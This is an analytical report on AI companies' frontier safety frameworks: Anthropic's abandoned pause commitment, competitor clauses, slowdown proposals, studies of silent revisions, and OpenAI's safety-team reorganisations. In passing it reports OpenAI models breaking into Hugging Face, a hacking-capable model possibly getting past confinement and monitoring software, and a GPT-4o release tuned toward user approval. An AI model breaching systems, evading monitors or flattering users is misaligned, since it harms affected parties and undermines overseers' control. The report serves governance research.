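Anthropic's revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, it gave the Trust power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. In July, the company promised to disclose where it had redacted the public reports, but it stopped guaranteeing the completely unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance and now requires that at least 200 employees receive it.

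### Anthropic's reasons

The company gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but evidence that left its own staff unsure was unlikely to persuade them.

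Governments had also done little, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, a research institute, describes the highest level on its security scale for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

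Anthropic concluded that if a careful company paused alone, it would fall behind and the least careful companies would set the pace. The argument is coherent, but it depends on how far ahead the other companies are, how long the pause lasts and whether a public pause would make governments act. Anthropic admitted in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model lacked a dangerous capability, because declaring that it had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the justifications for the rewrite, and say that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has explained the company's reasoning at length. Karnofsky also acknowledged that moving away from implied unilateral pauses was the biggest change in version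 3.0.

There is better public evidence that this incentive exists than that it has had an effect. Anthropic chose caution on biology in 2025 despite its doubts, but its record on automated AI research is harder to interpret. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

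### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics thought Anthropic had won trust with a promise that required no sacrifice in 2023, then withdrew it once keeping it looked expensive. Williams and Freund, who ended up fairly sympathetic to the change, report that some people lost confidence in the company's other commitments. They also think a real pause would have been a credible warning, because companies don't stop selling a product for show. A Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the launch would not get the same reaction. They argue that if Anthropic truly believes only collective action can work, it should push harder for regulation.

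Its defenders reply that the promise was always conditional because of the competitor clause. That is true of the version in force from October 2024, but the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency and did not count rivals' models as an excuse. Many people apparently understood the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

They find another defence more convincing. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually stopped, which it thought would be harmful. It could have kept the wording and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down the risks. Instead, it admitted that the promise no longer described its plans. That was better than keeping a promise it didn't intend to honour, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic needed to give up so much. Williams and Freund suggest that it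 could have promised minimum spending on the roadmap's goals, or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability.

I would not call this a breach, to borrow the legal term, because

 nothing on the public record shows Anthropic training or releasing a model that its policy prohibited at the time. It changed the rule shortly before the rule might have applied. In the terms used for other practices, the company abandoned its unilateral pause commitment. The new reports and reviews replaced some of the information that a pause would have given the world, but not the constraint on Anthropic itself.

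### The first threshold under the new policy

By its own judgement, Anthropic crossed its one remaining threshold for automated AI research in November 2026. The threshold requires AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times more computing power and three times more efficient algorithms, for a combined gain of a factor of nine. Doubling that rate means a factor of about 81, or two normal years of progress in one.

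METR, an outside organisation, had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress was 1.97 times the baseline rate, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold on 8 July, so that a steady or slowing overall trend would not count as crossing it even if AI was sustaining that trend. There is no evidence that this revision decided the result, but much can depend on the definition when the figure is 1.97 and the threshold is 2.

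On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that this model probably had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. Counting expected acceleration is sensible, since waiting for test scores to confirm a faster trend would delay the decision until after the research had happened.

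Under the 2023 policy, a company that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards had to stop. Under the current policy, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish the results. It doesn't have to delay anything unless one of the conditions about competitors applies. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic will have trouble finding clear evidence of a significant lead.

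The reviews have been more informative than the old policy's reports, within limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions. Readers know that an independent group saw the evidence, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

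### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Clauses that let a developer take rivals' actions into account spread quickly. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, and by April 2025 three other leading developers also had them in their frameworks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of models at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level and launched it after some weeks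 of delay.

Google DeepMind made a softer promise in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. If the available safeguards are insufficient, the company's response "may involve" pausing deployment or development. DeepMind also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others across the field "adopt similar protocols". This left it free to treat much of its framework as conditional a year before Anthropic rewrote its own.

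Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has the bluntest instruction, "Stop development", for a model whose critical risk Meta cannot reduce. But the risk is critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta lists, so it is not critical if a rival's model already offers the same help. Meta put the competitor condition in the risk threshold, where a reader looking for an escape clause could easily miss it.

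All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, but each sets its own thresholds, so a company can arguably take competitors into account and still honour the commitments. OpenAI's conditions are the hardest to abuse, because OpenAI would have to announce that it was using them. The other three companies' clauses predate Anthropic's version 3.0, so they were not copied from it. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies may now cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without adopting its reports.

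### What the frameworks kept in place

Bioweapons safeguards have lasted much better than promises to pause. Anthropic's current policy requires classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, and the company reports that some other developers have introduced similar filters. Anthropic has also kept testing its own filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for them. Anthropic tested this by comparing an automated attack system with bounties run between April and September. It graded the result itself, but it had published the goal and the deadline in advance.

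Anthropic kept less of its plans for more capable models. It never fully defined its ASL-4 safeguards. It moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, and it dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its list without explaining why.

Cost accounts for most of this difference. Anthropic could build the bioweapons filters alone, at what it called reasonable cost, and most customers never ask about pathogens. Security against a hostile state would be far more expensive and may not be possible without government help. A pause would cost more the longer it lasted, and nobody could predict how long that would be. The framework may still have mattered, since Anthropic credits it with making the filters a condition of launch. It seems to have had the most influence where the company could meet the requirement and still release on schedule.

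### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

Companies that will not stop alone could slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies must slow how fast models improve. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

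Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose halting training. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some other large AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown within days.

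The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

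Companies weakened their frameworks before the lawsuit, so it can't be the cause, but it does make the collective action problem harder to solve. A company that believes it can't pause alone now has to worry that agreeing to pause with others is illegal. Altman's position suggests one way around this, which is for each company to improve its own safety without any agreement on speed.

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He asked for laws that would let the government block dangerous models and would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, as an experiment.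 It had also delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) described the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company, which had gone public that month.

Critics mostly thought the offer too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called it inadequate and argued that a driver in thick fog near a cliff should stop the car. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used his group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are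 medians of very wide ranges. Lifland welcomed the experiment as practice but wanted an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind the offer, which is for Anthropic to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices. He thought this also encourages them to race for more powerful AI.

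In November, Anthropic accepted delays that no promise required, while OpenAI and Google were free to continue. So a leading company can slow down alone for several weeks, even just after going public. But the case for version 3.0 was about a much longer stop with no clear end, and six weeks of delay can't show whether Anthropic would survive one.

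## Measuring how commitments are kept and rewritten

Anthropic announced that it was giving up its unilateral pause commitment and explained why at length. Most changes to safety promises get far less attention, and a few famous cases can't show how common such changes are. Several groups have therefore tried to count how often companies keep or change their promises, some by checking the promises against companies' public records and others by comparing successive versions of the same policy.

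### The White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had accepted the White House pledges by the end of 2024. It split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The red-teaming pledge, for example, became three indicators: whether a company attacks its own models, whether it has outsiders do so, and whether these exercises cover all the risks the pledge names. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

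The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's existing business better. If so, a company may have scored high because it had promised to do what it was already doing.

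Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. Many earned those points automatically because they make no image or audio models, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as both 17% and 23%, and the difference matches the effect of counting Palantir, a data-analysis company, as meeting all three security indicators instead of none. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. All 16 companies published something about what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations.

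A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the companies had never promised to publish any, except under the pledge on public reporting. Secrecy about weight security may be wise, though for each of the three security indicators, at least one company met it publicly. The method can also be too generous. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Because every indicator is scored yes or no, a company would keep its point for outside red-teaming even if it cut the testing from six weeks to four days.

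### Tracing 710 commitments through their revisions

Wang and colleagues could treat the pledges as fixed, but companies keep rewriting their own safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this rewriting a reader could discover from the companies' own announcements. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers, and traced 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which a company takes on a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". The coding had three steps:

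1. Find each commitment's counterpart in the later version, and record whether the company retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations. A commitment with no counterpart in the earlier version is an addition, and one that became both stronger and weaker counts as weakened.
2. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the scope, the trigger, who must act, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping an illustrative example is not.
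3. Read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if a reader would learn that this commitment, or a recognisable class of commitments, had moved in this direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment or its class but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent.

The silent revision rate has two forms, which differ only in how they treat the partly announced changes:

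Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The lenient rate of unannounced changes is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%. The strict rate, which also counts the partly announced changes, is (31 + 27) ÷ 86, or 67%.

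Anthropic announced some of the changes, including the end of unilateral pauses. It only partly announced a change to what triggers a full risk assessment. In version 2.2, the triggers included a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model. Anthropic's post gave the timetable for its new Risk Reports but didn't mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger. The changes it didn't announce included dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

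Both rates can mislead because they count every change equally. A reader who cared mainly about the pause commitment would have learned what they needed from Anthropic's 2026 announcement, despite its strict rate of 67%. The October 2024 revision has a better strict rate, 56%, but one of its silent changes was important. Where the original policy had required a pause or delay, version 2.0 let two senior executives approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account.

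| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
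| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

Companies gave accounts of eight of the revisions. These accounts omitted 64% of the 392 material changes in those revisions under the strict rule, and 30% under the lenient one. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 additions. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower it to about 48%, so the 75% doesn't prove that the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

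Companies were also less likely to tell readers that a promise had become weaker than that one had become stronger. Under the strict rule, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient rule, the shares were 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned the general subject about equally often in both cases.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Two revisions from April 2026 went against the general trend. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. It significantly weakened the rule for high-risk models, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but disclosed this in its changelog. Meta had been less open in March 2025, when it replaced its framework with an altered file that still carried the version number 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

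In version 3.1, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. This revision had the lowest strict rate of any, but all six weakenings were silent under the strict rule, compared with two of the ten strengthenings. In the previous revision, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but one threshold for AI research had changed from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024 to progress substantially accelerating from "historical rates", which is harder to test.

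xAI has no silent revision rate at all, because Zhu found no account of any of its four revisions. In the latest, from June 2026, the company dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a particular test and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk. The overall rates therefore leave out the company that explained the least.

### What the coding can support

Zhu relied heavily on language models. A Claude model helped with the first pass. Zhu then ruled on 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Claude models also ran the later reliability checks, and no other person coded the texts independently. A second human coder would have been especially useful because Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the main rates.

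The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether the company had announced it. Two other Claude models coded a sample, and their agreement with Zhu on this last question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. We can therefore be more confident in the strict rate, and in the finding that weakenings outnumbered strengthenings, than in the lenient rate.

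A company that leaves a change out of its changelog may not have meant to hide it. The people writing the changelog may be most interested in what they have just added, or may summarise the revision by theme and overlook individual promises. Changelogs omit weakenings more often than other changes, which Zhu thinks fits decoupling better than simple oversight, but Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

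### Legal duties to explain a revision

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Signatories of the EU Code must assess their frameworks at least once a year. When they update a framework, they must include a changelog describing how and why the text changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to list every commitment it changed.

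A changelog can record a change without making clear what changed. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to every twelve. Its changelog described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The entry gives a reason, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the reviews had become half as frequent. The new interval matches the EU Code's minimum, so the legal minimum may have given Microsoft a reason to do less.

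Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would meet most of that requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes. If Anthropic had published only its written summaries, two of those changes would have counted as silent under the strict rule. But a redline doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones, and a company could comply while making so many small corrections that readers miss the important changes.

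The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions finished before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five finished afterwards. This comparison can't show what the law did:

- The groups are tiny and contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later one.
- The EU's duties began in August 2025, so DeepMind's version 3.0, from that September, belongs to the "before" group although European rules already applied.
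- SB 53 asks for a justification, not a list of changes. Perfect compliance could leave the silent revision rate exactly where it was.

The xAI revision of June 2026 is a more direct test, because Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no justification for them. Whether this broke SB 53 depends on whether xAI counts as a large developer and whether the changes amount to a "material modification", which the law doesn't define.

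### Scoring the frameworks themselves

A revised framework can retain all its earlier commitments and still contain very few. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how much twelve frameworks promise, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a firm commitment a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

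Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The deliberately demanding standard explains only part of these low scores, because a company that combined the best clause for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The frameworks scored lowest on finding risks that nobody had listed in advance, where no company scored above 10%, and on measures against losing control of a model, where the median was 6%.

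The scores cover what the documents promise, not what the companies do. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, which still contained the pause commitment. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

Rescoring companies that revised their frameworks during the study also showed which clauses had lowered their scores. In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. The same revision removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in xAI's draft. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have had a good technical reason for removing the thresholds, but it published no explanation, and the timing is hard to defend without one.

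### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. Each expert decides how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators, and the institute averages their grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
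|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F |
| Mistral (France) | – | F |

Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI's summer score of 2.28 is a C in the institute's table but a C+ in one place in its text, and a C+ corresponds to 2.3. The summer edition also added indicators for serious incidents and military use. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, so some of its fall may reflect missing information. An overall grade can also hide the loss of a particular practice. The panel sharply criticised Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitment, but the company's grade stayed at C+.

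The Future of Life Institute campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI and openly intends the Index to put reputational pressure on companies. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company could reasonably reject that policy and still run careful tests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns, and quotes Mistral's objection that the method penalises open models, whose safeguards customers can build themselves. Readers can check the facts behind a grade in the published evidence, but the experts' individual grades are confidential.

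Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and cited the growing number of companies taking part. Participation has grown since the first edition, but not recently. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the winter survey, and five of nine answered in the summer.

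## Safety teams and their authority

A safety framework can require a company to test its models and hold back dangerous ones, but it depends on staff to run the tests and senior leaders to agree to wait. Since 2023 OpenAI has closed three of the teams it set up to prepare for more powerful AI, and Google, Microsoft and Meta have broken up or reorganised similar teams. Closing a team doesn't always end its work, and a team can keep its name long after it has lost the power to change a launch.

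A team testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon needs biologists as well as engineers, a nearly final version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and enough computing power to run thousands of attempts. The release process has to require the team's findings while there is still time to act on them. If the findings are bad and the product managers still want to launch, someone with the rank to overrule them has to back the team. Without that support, even excellent research can have no effect on a release. The testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o "felt" slightly off had access to the model and reported their doubts in time, but OpenAI launched it because the usage figures looked good.

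### Central teams and embedded specialists

A company can put its safety specialists in one central team or inside the groups that build its models and products. The main argument for a central team is independence, since its managers don't earn credit for launching on time. A central team can also notice combinations of risks that two specialists in separate groups might miss if each found an acceptable result. For example, OpenAI's safety framework says that a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods might get past the software that confines and monitors it, which would weaken OpenAI's protection against every other risk.

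The case for embedding specialists is that they know the system better and can object sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that a central team can become a place where a company files warnings instead of acting on them, and that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for that reason. With GPT-4o, for example, a specialist in the training group could have questioned the new reward for users' thumbs-up ratings when engineers added it, well before any tester saw the result.

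Who safety specialists report to probably matters more than where they sit. A specialist embedded in a product team may report to a manager who has a launch date to meet. A company can avoid this conflict of interest by letting specialists work beside the engineers while someone outside the product group decides their pay and promotion, as many companies do with lawyers and accountants.

### The teams OpenAI closed

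OpenAI's four best-known safety teams had quite different jobs:

| Team | Dates | Task | What happened to the staff and the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Alignment research continued in other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AI that matches people at most work | The chief economist took over its economic research, and other staff moved elsewhere |
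| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Promote OpenAI's mission of making such AI benefit everyone | Six or seven people moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | From late 2023 | Test models for catastrophic risks and plan safeguards | The Financial Times reported its closure, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most ambitious task and received the most specific promise of resources. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and longtime safety researcher Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to complete the task. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Because the company kept buying chips, this was less than 20% of its total computing power. OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the allocation over the four years, so the team could have received an equal share each year or very little until the end.

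The team never got the computing power, according to a Fortune report cited by the newsletter Obsolete. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of the allocation may not have been due yet, only ten months into a four-year plan, but closing the team removed the group that was supposed to receive it.

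Another co-founder, John Schulman, took over alignment research, then left for Anthropic in August. That month Fortune (2024) published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, that the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Given his position, the count is only rough evidence. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms.

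Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on readiness for human-level AI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. One reason he gave was the limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for human-level AI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI then disbanded his team. Brundage explained where the economic research would go but not what the rest of the team would do, according to Fortune (2024).

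Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the third closure and said the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". According to Çıtak (2026), OpenAI said the staff would do similar work in their new roles. Achiam resigned five months later, in July. Gizmodo thought Mission Alignment seemed to be Superalignment's successor, but the newer team was tiny and had a different task. Its closure probably removed less protection than Superalignment's, because its stated purpose was to promote a mission, not to test or control models.

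### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team was closest to release decisions. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates OpenAI's first safety framework to 18 December 2023 and says it provided for both the team and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's preparedness team changed leaders often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 and became, in his own words, an "intern" on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson then said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all the governance. In February 2026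 OpenAI hired a new head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* cites the newspaper as saying that existing groups had taken over the team's responsibilities, with different groups handling cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the change "deeper integration" of safety, research and model development.

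OpenAI denied the closure. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on 18 August.

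In both accounts, different senior people lead the work on each subject, and the work continues. The accounts differ on whether those leaders still form one team. The Next Web adds that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study AI that improves itself, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI's description is very close to the one its spokesperson gave in April 2025, so the change that the Financial Times reported as a closure may largely have been a return to an earlier structure after five months with a dedicated head.

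It matters more whether these specialists have a manager who is independent of the people building the models. The Next Web's original article placed them inside "the teams shipping the product", but if they report to Jain, they have a safety executive above them. Their independence is still limited, because Jain reports to Mia Glaese, OpenAI's new vice-president of research and safety. OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. Glaese may now settle disagreements between research and safety, since she is responsible for both.

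There is good evidence that the testing survived. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it then delayed. Preparedness existed to support this kind of judgement. But the finding came about a week after the reported reorganisation, and much of the preparation had probably taken place under the old structure, so it can't show how well the new one works.

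### Who can overrule the safety staff

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether to release a risky model:

1. Staff test the model and its safeguards and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It tries to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
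3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leaders but cannot veto their decisions. They can also decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and control the resources for safeguards. They could decline to reappoint a member who objects too often. There is a reasonable argument for not letting the group delay decisions indefinitely, since it might hold up an urgent safety fix. But OpenAI could have prevented such delays without letting the chief executive release a model against the group's advice.

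Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, so they have some chance of noticing if leaders overrule the group. The public has less information. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it didn't name the group's members, though a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal was leading it. She left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

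The board is the only formal check on the chief executive. When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He had left by September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. This made the committee more independent, although it still gets much of its information from the executives it oversees.

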